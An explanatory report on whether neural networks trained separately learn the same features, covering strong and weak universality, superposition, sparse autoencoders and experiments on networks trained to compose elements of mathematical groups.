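# Strong and weak universality: do different neural networks learn the same features?

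## What is universality, and why does it matter for interpreting neural networks?

Universality is the hypothesis that different neural networks, trained on similar tasks, learn similar internal features and circuits. It matters for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained network does by working out the computation inside it. This can take months for a single network, and training a second one produces different weights, often billions of them. If universality is true, much of what researchers find in one network also holds for others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the hypothesis its current form in *Zoom In*, an essay that grew out of their study of a single image classifier, InceptionV1.

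### Neurons, activations and seeds

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, called its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for every input. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

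Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network does well on its examples. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two networks trained with the same architecture and data but different seeds end up with different weights, though they usually perform almost equally well. They are the simplest test case for universality because only the random choices differ between the two runs.

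### How the same network can look different

Some of the differences between two such networks are empty. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons, and let its task be XOR: the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. These weights solve it:

output = 1 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Neuron 1 counts the inputs that are on. Neuron 2 fires only when both are on, and its outgoing weight of −2 then cancels the count. If we swap the two neurons, keeping each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight with it, neuron 1 becomes the "both on" detector and neuron 2 becomes the counter. The network still adds the same two terms, only in the other order, so its output is the same for every input. The task doesn't favour either order. In large networks too, there is no particular reason to expect neuron 17 of one model to correspond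 to neuron 17 of another.

A layer of 512 neurons can be rearranged in 512 factorial ways, or roughly 10 to the power 1,166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10 to the power 3,498 for a plain network with three layers of that width, and 10 to the power 55,109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10 to the power 82. All the rearranged versions of a network compute the same function, and only the seed determines which one a training run reaches. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

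Other differences are real. The following weights also solve XOR:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In the difference network, one neuron fires when only the first input is on, and another fires when only the second is on. The table compares this network with the counting network.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Counting network: count | Counting network: both on | Counting network: output | Difference network: only x₁ | Difference network: only x₂ | Difference network: output |
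|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on the task's four inputs, yet no reordering or rescaling turns a counter into an "only x₁" detector. Their outputs differ in the last row, an input outside the task, so they don't compute the same function overall. Training also produces such differences. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that compute different functions. They also measured how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, and the resulting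 patterns were almost uncorrelated between the two families.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ internally. When a network has more neurons than it needs, some can be active without affecting the output, for instance because their outgoing weights are zero. Theiss and colleagues added such neurons to obtain networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated activation patterns. Universality is a claim about what remains after we set aside differences that don't affect what a network computes, and it takes some care to separate these from the differences that do.

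### Features, superposition and circuits

In most networks, some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so comparing two networks takes more than matching their neurons one to one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah's group found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

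For this reason, researchers work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel or the fact that a text is in Korean. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and that the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A neuron that represents only one feature is a special case, where the direction lies along that neuron's axis. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. The assumption has exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability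 for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes language-model features for the days of the week that form a circle and so need more than one direction.

Word embeddings show why reordering axes is sometimes not enough to compare two models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse of M before the next weights, which changes all the axes but leaves the model's behavior the same. The individual axes in such a layer therefore mean nothing. Axes become meaningful where the architecture treats them separately, typically by applying a function such as ReLU to each one, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only in those cases. Other layers have directions that can be compared between models, but no neurons to pair up.

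The leading explanation for why a network mixes unrelated things in one neuron is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has neurons by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses five features, x, into two dimensions, h = Wx, then reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the features are active most of the time, the trained model keeps the two most important ones and drops the other three. When each feature is rarely active, the model stores extra features, which interfere with each other somewhat. Five directions spread evenly over a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU removes this false reading, though it also weakens the true one. When several features are active at once, the errors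 add up and the bias no longer removes them, so superposition helps only when features are rarely active.

Superposition clearly occurs in toy models, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses this because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough room for all its features. If the hypothesis is right, two networks might have the same features but no neurons in common, because each has packed the features onto its neurons differently.

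To recover the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength on the given input, and b is a constant vector. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of the f's to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

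According to Barez and colleagues, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. Anyone comparing the SAE dictionaries of two networks therefore has to account for differences that come from the SAEs rather than the networks.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a car neuron, and its weights show that it is excited by window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah's group called this superposition because the network already had a clean car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others.

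### The claim of 2020 and its evidence

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it labels speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously. The third is that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even at the risk of being wrong. Their model was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly mistaken. The comparison fits fairly well, because the third claim in *Zoom In* had the least support.

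They called their own evidence "anecdotal". Researchers widely accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns filters for edges at various orientations. Beyond that layer, the group had seen two kinds of low-level feature recur: curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary with fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Both appeared in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). A couple of such features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene images, instead of the usual ImageNet.

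Earlier work on "convergent learning" had reported highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not think correlation was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. A fur texture detector and a dog body detector fire on many of the same pictures, but only the fur detector should fire on a picture of a fur coat. The group wanted researchers to establish what several features respond to, then show that those same features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, researchers would have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model. Olah and colleagues had done neither. They concluded that universality was probably true, but left open whether their low-level examples were the exception or the rule. That caution seems right. Every image classifier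 has to deal with edges and curves, so agreement on those features is weak evidence about later layers and even weaker evidence about language models.

### Three worlds for interpretability

Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could survive if universality turned out to be false, but that it would become a different kind of work. They sketched three possible worlds, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Researchers have found directions in the activation space of language models that can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request. Suppose someone has found such a direction in model A and has to draw conclusions about model B.

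In the best case, the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, and researchers can compile a "periodic table of visual features" to which each new model adds little. Model B then has the refusal feature too. Researchers still have to locate it, because the numbering of the neurons and the axes of the space don't correspond between models. But the account of what activates the feature, and of how earlier features build it, also applies to model B. What researchers learn from small models, which are far easier to take apart, would also apply to large ones.

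If universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers will have to limit themselves to a few models of special importance to society and hope, as the essay puts it, that "they stop changing every year". The essay compares this to a biology in which every species has an unrelated anatomy, where hardly anyone would study more than humans and a few domestic animals. Researchers who learned how model A refuses requests could not draw conclusions about model B, which may refuse by a different mechanism. Barez and colleagues make the same point about safety work, where even a complete understanding of one model might not generalise to others. Methods could still transfer, since one can train a sparse autoencoder on any model, but the findings would apply only to the model they came from.

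Besides saving labour, universality would give researchers a reason to take features seriously. If the same features keep appearing in networks trained from different seeds, they are less likely to be just a convenient description that researchers impose on a network after the fact. Bricken and colleagues took their own results on universality as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models.

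In intermediate cases, some findings transfer between models and researchers have to learn others from scratch. A researcher can then treat a finding about model A as a hypothesis about model B. Knowing what to look for helps a lot in a space of thousands of dimensions, but she has to run the test again before she relies on the answer. How useful this is depends on whether researchers can predict which findings will carry over. These may be findings about low-level features, or frequent ones, or perhaps only about the general strategy by which networks solve a task, while the features that carry it out differ. Bereska and Gavves call this last possibility weak universality and contrast it with strong universality, in which the features and circuits themselves recur.

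## What exactly do the strong and weak versions claim?

Universality was originally a single claim, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of language models, still defines it as several models developing the same features and circuits. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) split the claim in two after finding small networks that used the same algorithm with different features. They define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are underlying principles to discover, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their evidence favoured the weak version, so they recommend that researchers check their findings in many models.

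### Two later definitions

Bereska and Gavves keep this division but change both versions. Their strong version covers only the "core" features and circuits, so two networks may differ in minor ones. It applies to models trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. For their weak version, they list the random seed, the architecture, and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of the training steps) as sources of variation.

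Barez and colleagues instead define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. They define strong universality as models also converging on a shared form of the encoding itself, meaning the arrangement of inputs in activation space. They therefore count recurring features and circuits as support for the weak version. Under the other two definitions, recurring features, such as the curve detectors that Olah's group found in four image classifiers, are evidence for the strong version.

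Both reviews conclude that the evidence favours the weak version, but they mean different things by this. Bereska and Gavves mean that the features and circuits vary. Barez and colleagues mean that features and circuits do recur, but that the evidence for a shared encoding, which comes mostly from similarity scores between activation spaces, has proved fragile.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

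For example, suppose we add an idle neuron, like those Theiss and colleagues used, to the XOR network that counts its inputs. The neuron computes 10 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) but has an outgoing weight of zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activations in the original network, but activations 10 units apart in the enlarged one. Across all six pairs of inputs, the distances between activations in one network have a correlation of about −0.5 with those in the other.

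By the definition of Barez and colleagues, this pair shares an algorithm but not an encoding, so it fits weak universality and counts against the strong version. Under the other definitions, the answer depends on whether the idle neuron represents a feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts the criterion that activations represent a property only if the model uses the information for its task. The idle neuron does not meet this criterion, so the two networks have the same features and the same circuit, and the strong version holds for them.

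Whether models that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2) satisfy weak universality can depend on the definition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that two models with different initial weights can develop qualitatively different circuits for this task. If those circuits carry out different algorithms, the models violate weak universality as Barez and colleagues define it, but they can still satisfy Chughtai and colleagues' definition if some principle covers both circuits.

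Chughtai and colleagues had a specific principle in mind, an algorithm with definite steps, but their definition doesn't require a principle to be that specific. To describe how general a principle is, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr analysed information processing: the goal and overall logic of a computation, the algorithm and the way it represents data, and the physical implementation. At the level of goals, all networks that add correctly share the fact that they add, but a principle that general doesn't explain how any of them works.

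### What has to match

Two circuits can also agree in some respects and differ in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five such respects: what the components do, when they form during training, where they sit in the network, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space or activation space they occupy. He considers only a match in the first, function, strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same.

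Trott's study of attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the current one, illustrates how models can be alike in some of these respects and differ in others. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word in Pythia, a suite of open language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. Such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps across the models, but their location was less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Trott showed that the heads' behavior recurs, but because he measured only where they attend, he did not establish that they play the same part in the models' predictions.

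Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a similar split between two separately developed coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python constructs, such as loops, he measured what share of the active neurons responded to the construct itself and not just to its keyword. The two models ranked the constructs similarly, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 Rust constructs. But the signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they process it. The claim about what models represent goes a little far, because two models can devote similar shares of neurons to a loop without having the same loop feature.

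### A simple formalisation

None of the three definitions is stated as a formula, so this report uses its own notation, which is close to Trott's description of a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A training recipe r consists of a task, data, an architecture and a training procedure. A recipe and a seed s together produce one network, and F(r, s) is the set of that network's features.

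Strong: F(r, s) = F(r′, s′), up to relabelling, for all seeds s and s′ and all similar recipes r and r′

Weak: F(r, s) ⊆ U(r) for every seed s

U(r) is the feature family, the set of features that networks trained with recipe r may learn, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Suppose the family has six features and each network learns three of them. Under the weak version, a network could learn any of the 20 possible sets of three, while under the strong version every seed leads to the same set. The strong version therefore implies the weak one, with a family no larger than a single network's feature set. The same formulas work for circuits, but they leave out the algorithm, so a principle in the sense of Chughtai and colleagues is still needed to explain why the family contains these features and not others.

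"Up to relabelling" means that differences which don't affect the computation, such as the order of the neurons, don't count. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) objects that the 2020 hypothesis lacks a testable definition, and proposes that two networks have the same features if some rotation of activation space makes their directions match. Researchers have to choose which transformations to allow before they compare networks, because if they allow any transformation, every network matches every other.

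The notation also simplifies by treating F(r, s) as a plain fact about a network. Researchers infer features with tools, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* suggests that a network may not implement a unique algorithm, so if features are the building blocks of the algorithm, there may be no unique set of features either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold instead that each network has a single idealised explanation in terms of its learned structure. If they are wrong, both versions of universality are true or false only relative to a method for finding features.

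### Features with probabilities

A feature may appear in only some training runs, so we give each feature a probability p, the share of seeds for which networks trained with recipe r learn it. Under the strong version, every p is either 0 or 1. Under the weak version, p is 0 for features outside the family and can take any value from 0 to 1 for features inside it. In one task that Chughtai and colleagues studied, networks trained from 50 seeds learned two of the six possible features most often, three less often and one never.

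On this graded reading, the overlap between two networks is not enough to tell whether a family has a core of features that nearly every network learns. Suppose a family contains 100 common features, each with a probability of 0.9, and 1,000 rare ones, each with a probability of 0.1. An average network learns 90 common and 100 rare features, 190 in total. If two networks learn features independently, both learn a feature of probability p with probability p². On average they therefore share 81 common and 10 rare features, which is 48 percent of the 190. A uniform family of 396 features, each with a probability of 0.48, gives about the same total and overlap. But only the mixed family has a core that appears in nearly every network, much as Bereska and Gavves's strong version says. To tell the two families apart, researchers have to train many networks and count how often each feature appears.

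### What may differ between the networks

The strong version covers "all similar recipes", so how much it claims depends on how similar the recipes must be. Each row of the table adds another difference between the two networks.

| What may differ | Example | What the strong version then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Two runs of the same training program | The random choices don't affect which features form |
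| Size | Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters | Extra capacity adds no features |
| Architecture | AlexNet and InceptionV1 | The design doesn't favour particular features |
| Data | ImageNet and Places365 | Both datasets make the same features useful |
| Task | Classifying images and predicting text | Different goals call for the same features |

Each step makes the claim stronger, because the features have to be the same across a larger set of networks. Features can match across seeds but differ across architectures. If they already differ between seeds, varying the architecture too can't make them match. Trott found a small difference of this kind when he compared how attention to the preceding word developed over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

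Exact equality becomes implausible further down the table. A small network may not have room for everything a large one represents, so we can expect at most that its features also appear in the large one. A feature that detects Korean is useless to a model that has only seen English. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists studies that found similar activations across initial weights, widths, architectures, datasets and training objectives, and even between vision and language models. Those findings are encouraging, but networks with similar activations need not have identical features.

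The weak version avoids this problem because it allows the family to change with the recipe. But a researcher who knows the family for one recipe can't apply it to another until she knows how the family changes.

### Can the weak version fail?

One might object that the weak version rules nothing out. Someone can add any feature found in a new network to the family afterwards, and a family that includes every possible feature contains every network's feature set. A claim that fits every result isn't falsifiable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability one of their four conditions for a mechanistic explanation.

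The objection is right about a family that researchers put together after seeing what the networks learned. It fails if they specify the family in advance, the family is small compared with what could have appeared, and it predicts what new networks will contain. The group-composition tasks of Chughtai and colleagues meet these conditions because a mathematical theory gives a finite list of possible features for each task before anyone trains a network.

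For language models, researchers don't have such a list, but they can build one from some networks and test it on others. In the mixed family of 100 common and 1,000 rare features, a catalogue of ten networks will include practically all the common features, but each rare one has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, chance of being missing. An eleventh network will therefore contain about 35 features new to the catalogue, 18 percent of its total. After 30 networks, the next one will contain only about four, or 2 percent. If the family is limited, new features should thus become scarce as the catalogue grows. Chughtai and colleagues suggest starting with MultiBERT, a set of similar language models trained from different seeds, and examining how many mechanisms the models use for the same behavior.

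The weak version would be false for a given recipe if new features kept appearing at the same rate no matter how many networks researchers had catalogued, because there would then be no useful family of features. When the list of features comes from a theory, a single network that solves the task with a feature outside the list refutes the claim. Failing to find such a network is weaker evidence, because a feature that never appears in 50 runs could still appear with a probability of up to about 6 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level.

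A single feature that one network uses and another, similarly trained network lacks is enough to refute the strong version. To check that the difference doesn't come from the sparse autoencoder, researchers can train two sparse autoencoders on the same network and see whether both find the feature. Even then, a defender of the strong version could reply that the feature wasn't part of the core, or that the training recipes weren't similar enough. So defenders of the strong version, like those of the weak one, have to define their terms beforehand, by saying which features are core and which training recipes count as similar.

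## What did networks trained on group composition show?

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality on tasks for which mathematicians can list the possible features in advance. In each task, a small network has to combine two elements of a group, a type of mathematical structure of which clock arithmetic is a simple example. They analyzed one network in detail, then looked for the same computation in many others. Their analysis suggested that all the networks used the same algorithm, but the features that carried it out varied with the random seed.

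### Groups and their matrices

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the seven rotations that turn a regular heptagon onto itself form a group. Rotating by two steps and then by three is the same as rotating by five, and seven steps bring the heptagon back to where it started, so combining rotations is equivalent to addition modulo 7. This group is C₇, the cyclic group of seven elements.

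One can write a rotation by an angle θ as a 2 × 2 matrix with the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying the matrices of two rotations gives the matrix of the combined rotation. A group representation is any assignment of a matrix ρ(g) to each element g that has this property:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Here ab stands for a combined with b, which in modular addition means a + b.

C₇ has several group representations. One turns the number x into a rotation by x steps of 51.4 degrees, a seventh of a full turn. Two others use 2x and 3x steps. The three have frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and frequencies 4 to 6 repeat them in the opposite direction. All three are irreducible, meaning that no choice of axes splits their matrices into smaller blocks that act separately. Putting frequencies 1 and 2 into a single 4 × 4 matrix would just place two group representations side by side. Every group representation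 of a finite group breaks up into irreducible ones, and each finite group has only finitely many of those. Chughtai and colleagues treat each irreducible group representation as a feature, and the weights that use it as its circuit. They leave out the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element and so carries no information.

The last ingredient is the character, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal (its trace). For a rotation by θ, the character is 2 cos θ, so it is largest when θ is zero and the matrix is the identity. The same holds for every finite group. Combining an element with itself enough times gives the identity, so its matrix can't permanently stretch or shrink anything, and its eigenvalues all have absolute value 1. A d × d matrix has d eigenvalues, and they add up to d only if each one equals 1, in which case the matrix is the identity. For all other matrices the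 character is smaller.

### An algorithm in three steps

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses these facts to find c = ab:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c.

When c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the trace reaches its maximum. No other answer ties with it if ρ is faithful, meaning that it assigns a different matrix to every element. The first step is a lookup table, which a network can store in its embedding weights. The second step, matrix multiplication, is the only one that needs the nonlinear neurons. The third is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), which the output weights can compute.

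Suppose a network that adds modulo 7 receives a = 2 and b = 3. At frequency 1, it looks up rotations by 102.9 and 154.3 degrees and multiplies them, which gives a rotation by 257.1 degrees. To score an answer c, it rotates back by c steps of 51.4 degrees and takes the trace of the resulting rotation matrix. For c = 5, the remaining rotation is 0 degrees and the score is 2. For c = 4, it is 51.4 degrees and the score is 1.25. A network that uses frequency 2 does the same with all angles doubled.

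| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.45 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.80 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 |
| Sum of both | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 |

Both networks answer 5 by following the same three steps, but the correlation between their features across the seven inputs is exactly zero, as is the correlation between their scores in the table. Someone who compared the networks only by correlating their features would conclude that they had nothing in common.

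A network can also use several features and add up their scores, as in the last row. Every feature gives the right answer a high score, but the scores for wrong answers vary from feature to feature, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.75 to 3.2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already found this algorithm for addition modulo 113. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 30 percent of all possible sums. The networks first memorised these examples and began to get the remaining sums right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement called grokking. The network they analysed in detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and five cosine waves with these frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Deleting these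 frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues described the computation in terms of trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Multiplying two rotation matrices gives this same identity in the top left entry of the result. Chughtai and colleagues recognised that the identities were a special case of matrix multiplication, which works for any finite group.

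### Inside one network

The most detailed analysis used S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The order matters when combining two rearrangements, unlike when adding two numbers. With three objects, for example, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first.

Of the six non-trivial features of S₅, the sign and standard features matter most here. The sign feature is a single number, +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. It isn't faithful, because 60 rearrangements share each value, so a network using it alone could rule out half the answers but couldn't solve the task. The standard feature is a 4 × 4 matrix derived from the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle a list of five numbers. Shuffling never changes the sum of the numbers, so the direction corresponding to the sum can be separated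 out, leaving four dimensions.

The standard feature's score is the number of objects that an answer puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4. The closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, put three objects in the right place and score 2. The sign feature gives these answers −1, so the two features complement each other well.

The main model was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40 percent of all pairs for 250,000 passes, using weight decay to penalize large weights. They then looked for traces of the algorithm at each stage of the network.

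The researchers first compared the model's output scores with those of each feature. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard feature, 0.509 for the sign feature, and zero for the other four. Together, the standard and sign features explained 84.8 percent of the variance. When the researchers replaced the model's scores with the best mixture of the two, its loss on unseen pairs fell by 70 percent, so the part that the algorithm didn't explain was mostly noise.

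The embeddings could have used up to 120 independent directions, but they used only 17, with 16 for the entries of the standard matrix and one for the sign. These two features accounted for practically all the variance in the input embeddings and 94 percent of it in the output weights.

The hidden neurons divided up just as neatly. Seven dealt only with the sign feature, 119 only with the standard feature, and two never fired. The sign neurons are simple enough to write down. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, four neurons can multiply them:

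ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

The last two terms are the same pair of neurons that computed XOR in the difference network, and the sign task is XOR with different labels. Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is harder, and ReLU neurons can only approximate it. The product ρ(ab) made up 11.3 percent of the variance in the standard neurons. Most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately, which are unnecessary after the algorithm's second step.

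Because the product's share was so small, the researchers deleted parts of the activations to test whether the model needed the product or whether it was a by-product of something else. The model's loss was normally 0.0000024, while guessing at random among 120 answers gives about 4.8. Deleting the standard feature's ρ(ab) raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the sign feature's ρ(ab) raised it to only 0.0009, which is consistent with a feature that helps but isn't essential. Deleting ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. When the researchers replaced the neurons' approximate entries of ρ(ab) with the exact ones, the loss again fell by 70 percent. These interventions make a strong case for the algorithm in this one model, because they show that the model depends on the product and not just that the product is present.

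### What the networks had in common

Chughtai and colleagues then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, for a total of 56 networks. The table lists how many features each network used, with one number per seed. A feature counts as used if the correlation between its scores and the network's was above 0.005.

| Group | What the elements do | Size | Possible features | Used by the four MLPs | Used by the four transformers |
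|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ | Add modulo 113 | 113 | 56 | 13, 11, 15, 10 | 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| C₁₁₈ | Add modulo 118 | 118 | 59 | 12, 12, 11, 12 | 5, 4, 4, 3 |
| D₅₉ | Rotate and reflect a regular 59-gon | 118 | 30 | 12, 10, 11, 9 | 4, 3, 3, 5 |
| D₆₁ | Rotate and reflect a regular 61-gon | 122 | 31 | 12, 15, 11, 11 | 9, 4, 4, 3 |
| S₅ | Rearrange five objects | 120 | 6 | 4, 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
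| S₆ | Rearrange six objects | 720 | 10 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
| A₅ | Rearrange five objects by an even number of swaps | 60 | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 1 |

The evidence for weak universality is that the algorithm fits all of these networks well. For every group, the features that an MLP used explained on average more than 99 percent of the variance in its input embeddings. For the transformers, the averages ranged from 94 to almost 100 percent. Deleting the products ρ(ab) from the hidden neurons raised the average loss to at least 5.95 in every group, which would not have happened if the networks had solved the task in an unrelated way.

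The algorithm fits less well at the output. It explains 93 to 99 percent of the variance in the scores of the networks that add modulo 113 or 118, but only 25 to 85 percent in all the others. The main S₅ model is at the top of that lower range, while the other three MLPs trained on S₅ reached only 39, 59 and 60 percent. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from the most favourable of these cases. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the neurons' imperfect multiplication, which leaves extra terms that the output weights can't fully filter out. This is plausible, since networks generally did as well or better when the researchers kept only the products. But others have since disputed that the networks learned this algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, holds that the earlier work had found no similarities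 across the group tasks.

The use of frequencies, at least, extends beyond these two architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also rely on a small number of frequencies.

### What changed with the seed

The four MLPs trained on C₁₁₃ differed only in their seeds, yet no frequency appeared in all four. On average, two of these networks shared 2.3 frequencies, compared with the 2.7 expected if each had drawn the same number at random from the 56 available. The frequencies a network learns therefore seem to vary roughly at random with the seed.

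The symmetry of this group makes the outcome less surprising. Doubling every number modulo 113 relabels the elements without changing the structure of the addition table, but it turns frequency 1 into frequency 2. Other multipliers can turn it into any other frequency. The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 2 comes after 1, so training doesn't favor one frequency over another. Features with different frequencies respond differently to the same inputs, but they are equally good and equally easy to learn, so strong universality is almost certain to fail on a task this symmetrical.

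S₅ is a fairer test because no relabelling turns one of its features into another. Besides the sign, it has two features that are 4 × 4 matrices (standard and standard-sign, which is standard multiplied by the sign), two that are 5 × 5, and one that is 6 × 6. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs on this group from 50 seeds. The features learned varied with the seed, but sign and standard appeared most often, standard-sign and the two 5 × 5 features less often and about equally, and the 6 × 6 feature never. Networks most commonly learned two features, typically sign and standard, but some learned more.

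Networks learned 5 × 5 features, although smaller features were more common overall. The researchers had predicted nothing larger than 4 × 4, because a 4 × 4 feature is enough to solve the task and they expected networks to prefer simple features. They used matrix size as a rough measure of simplicity.

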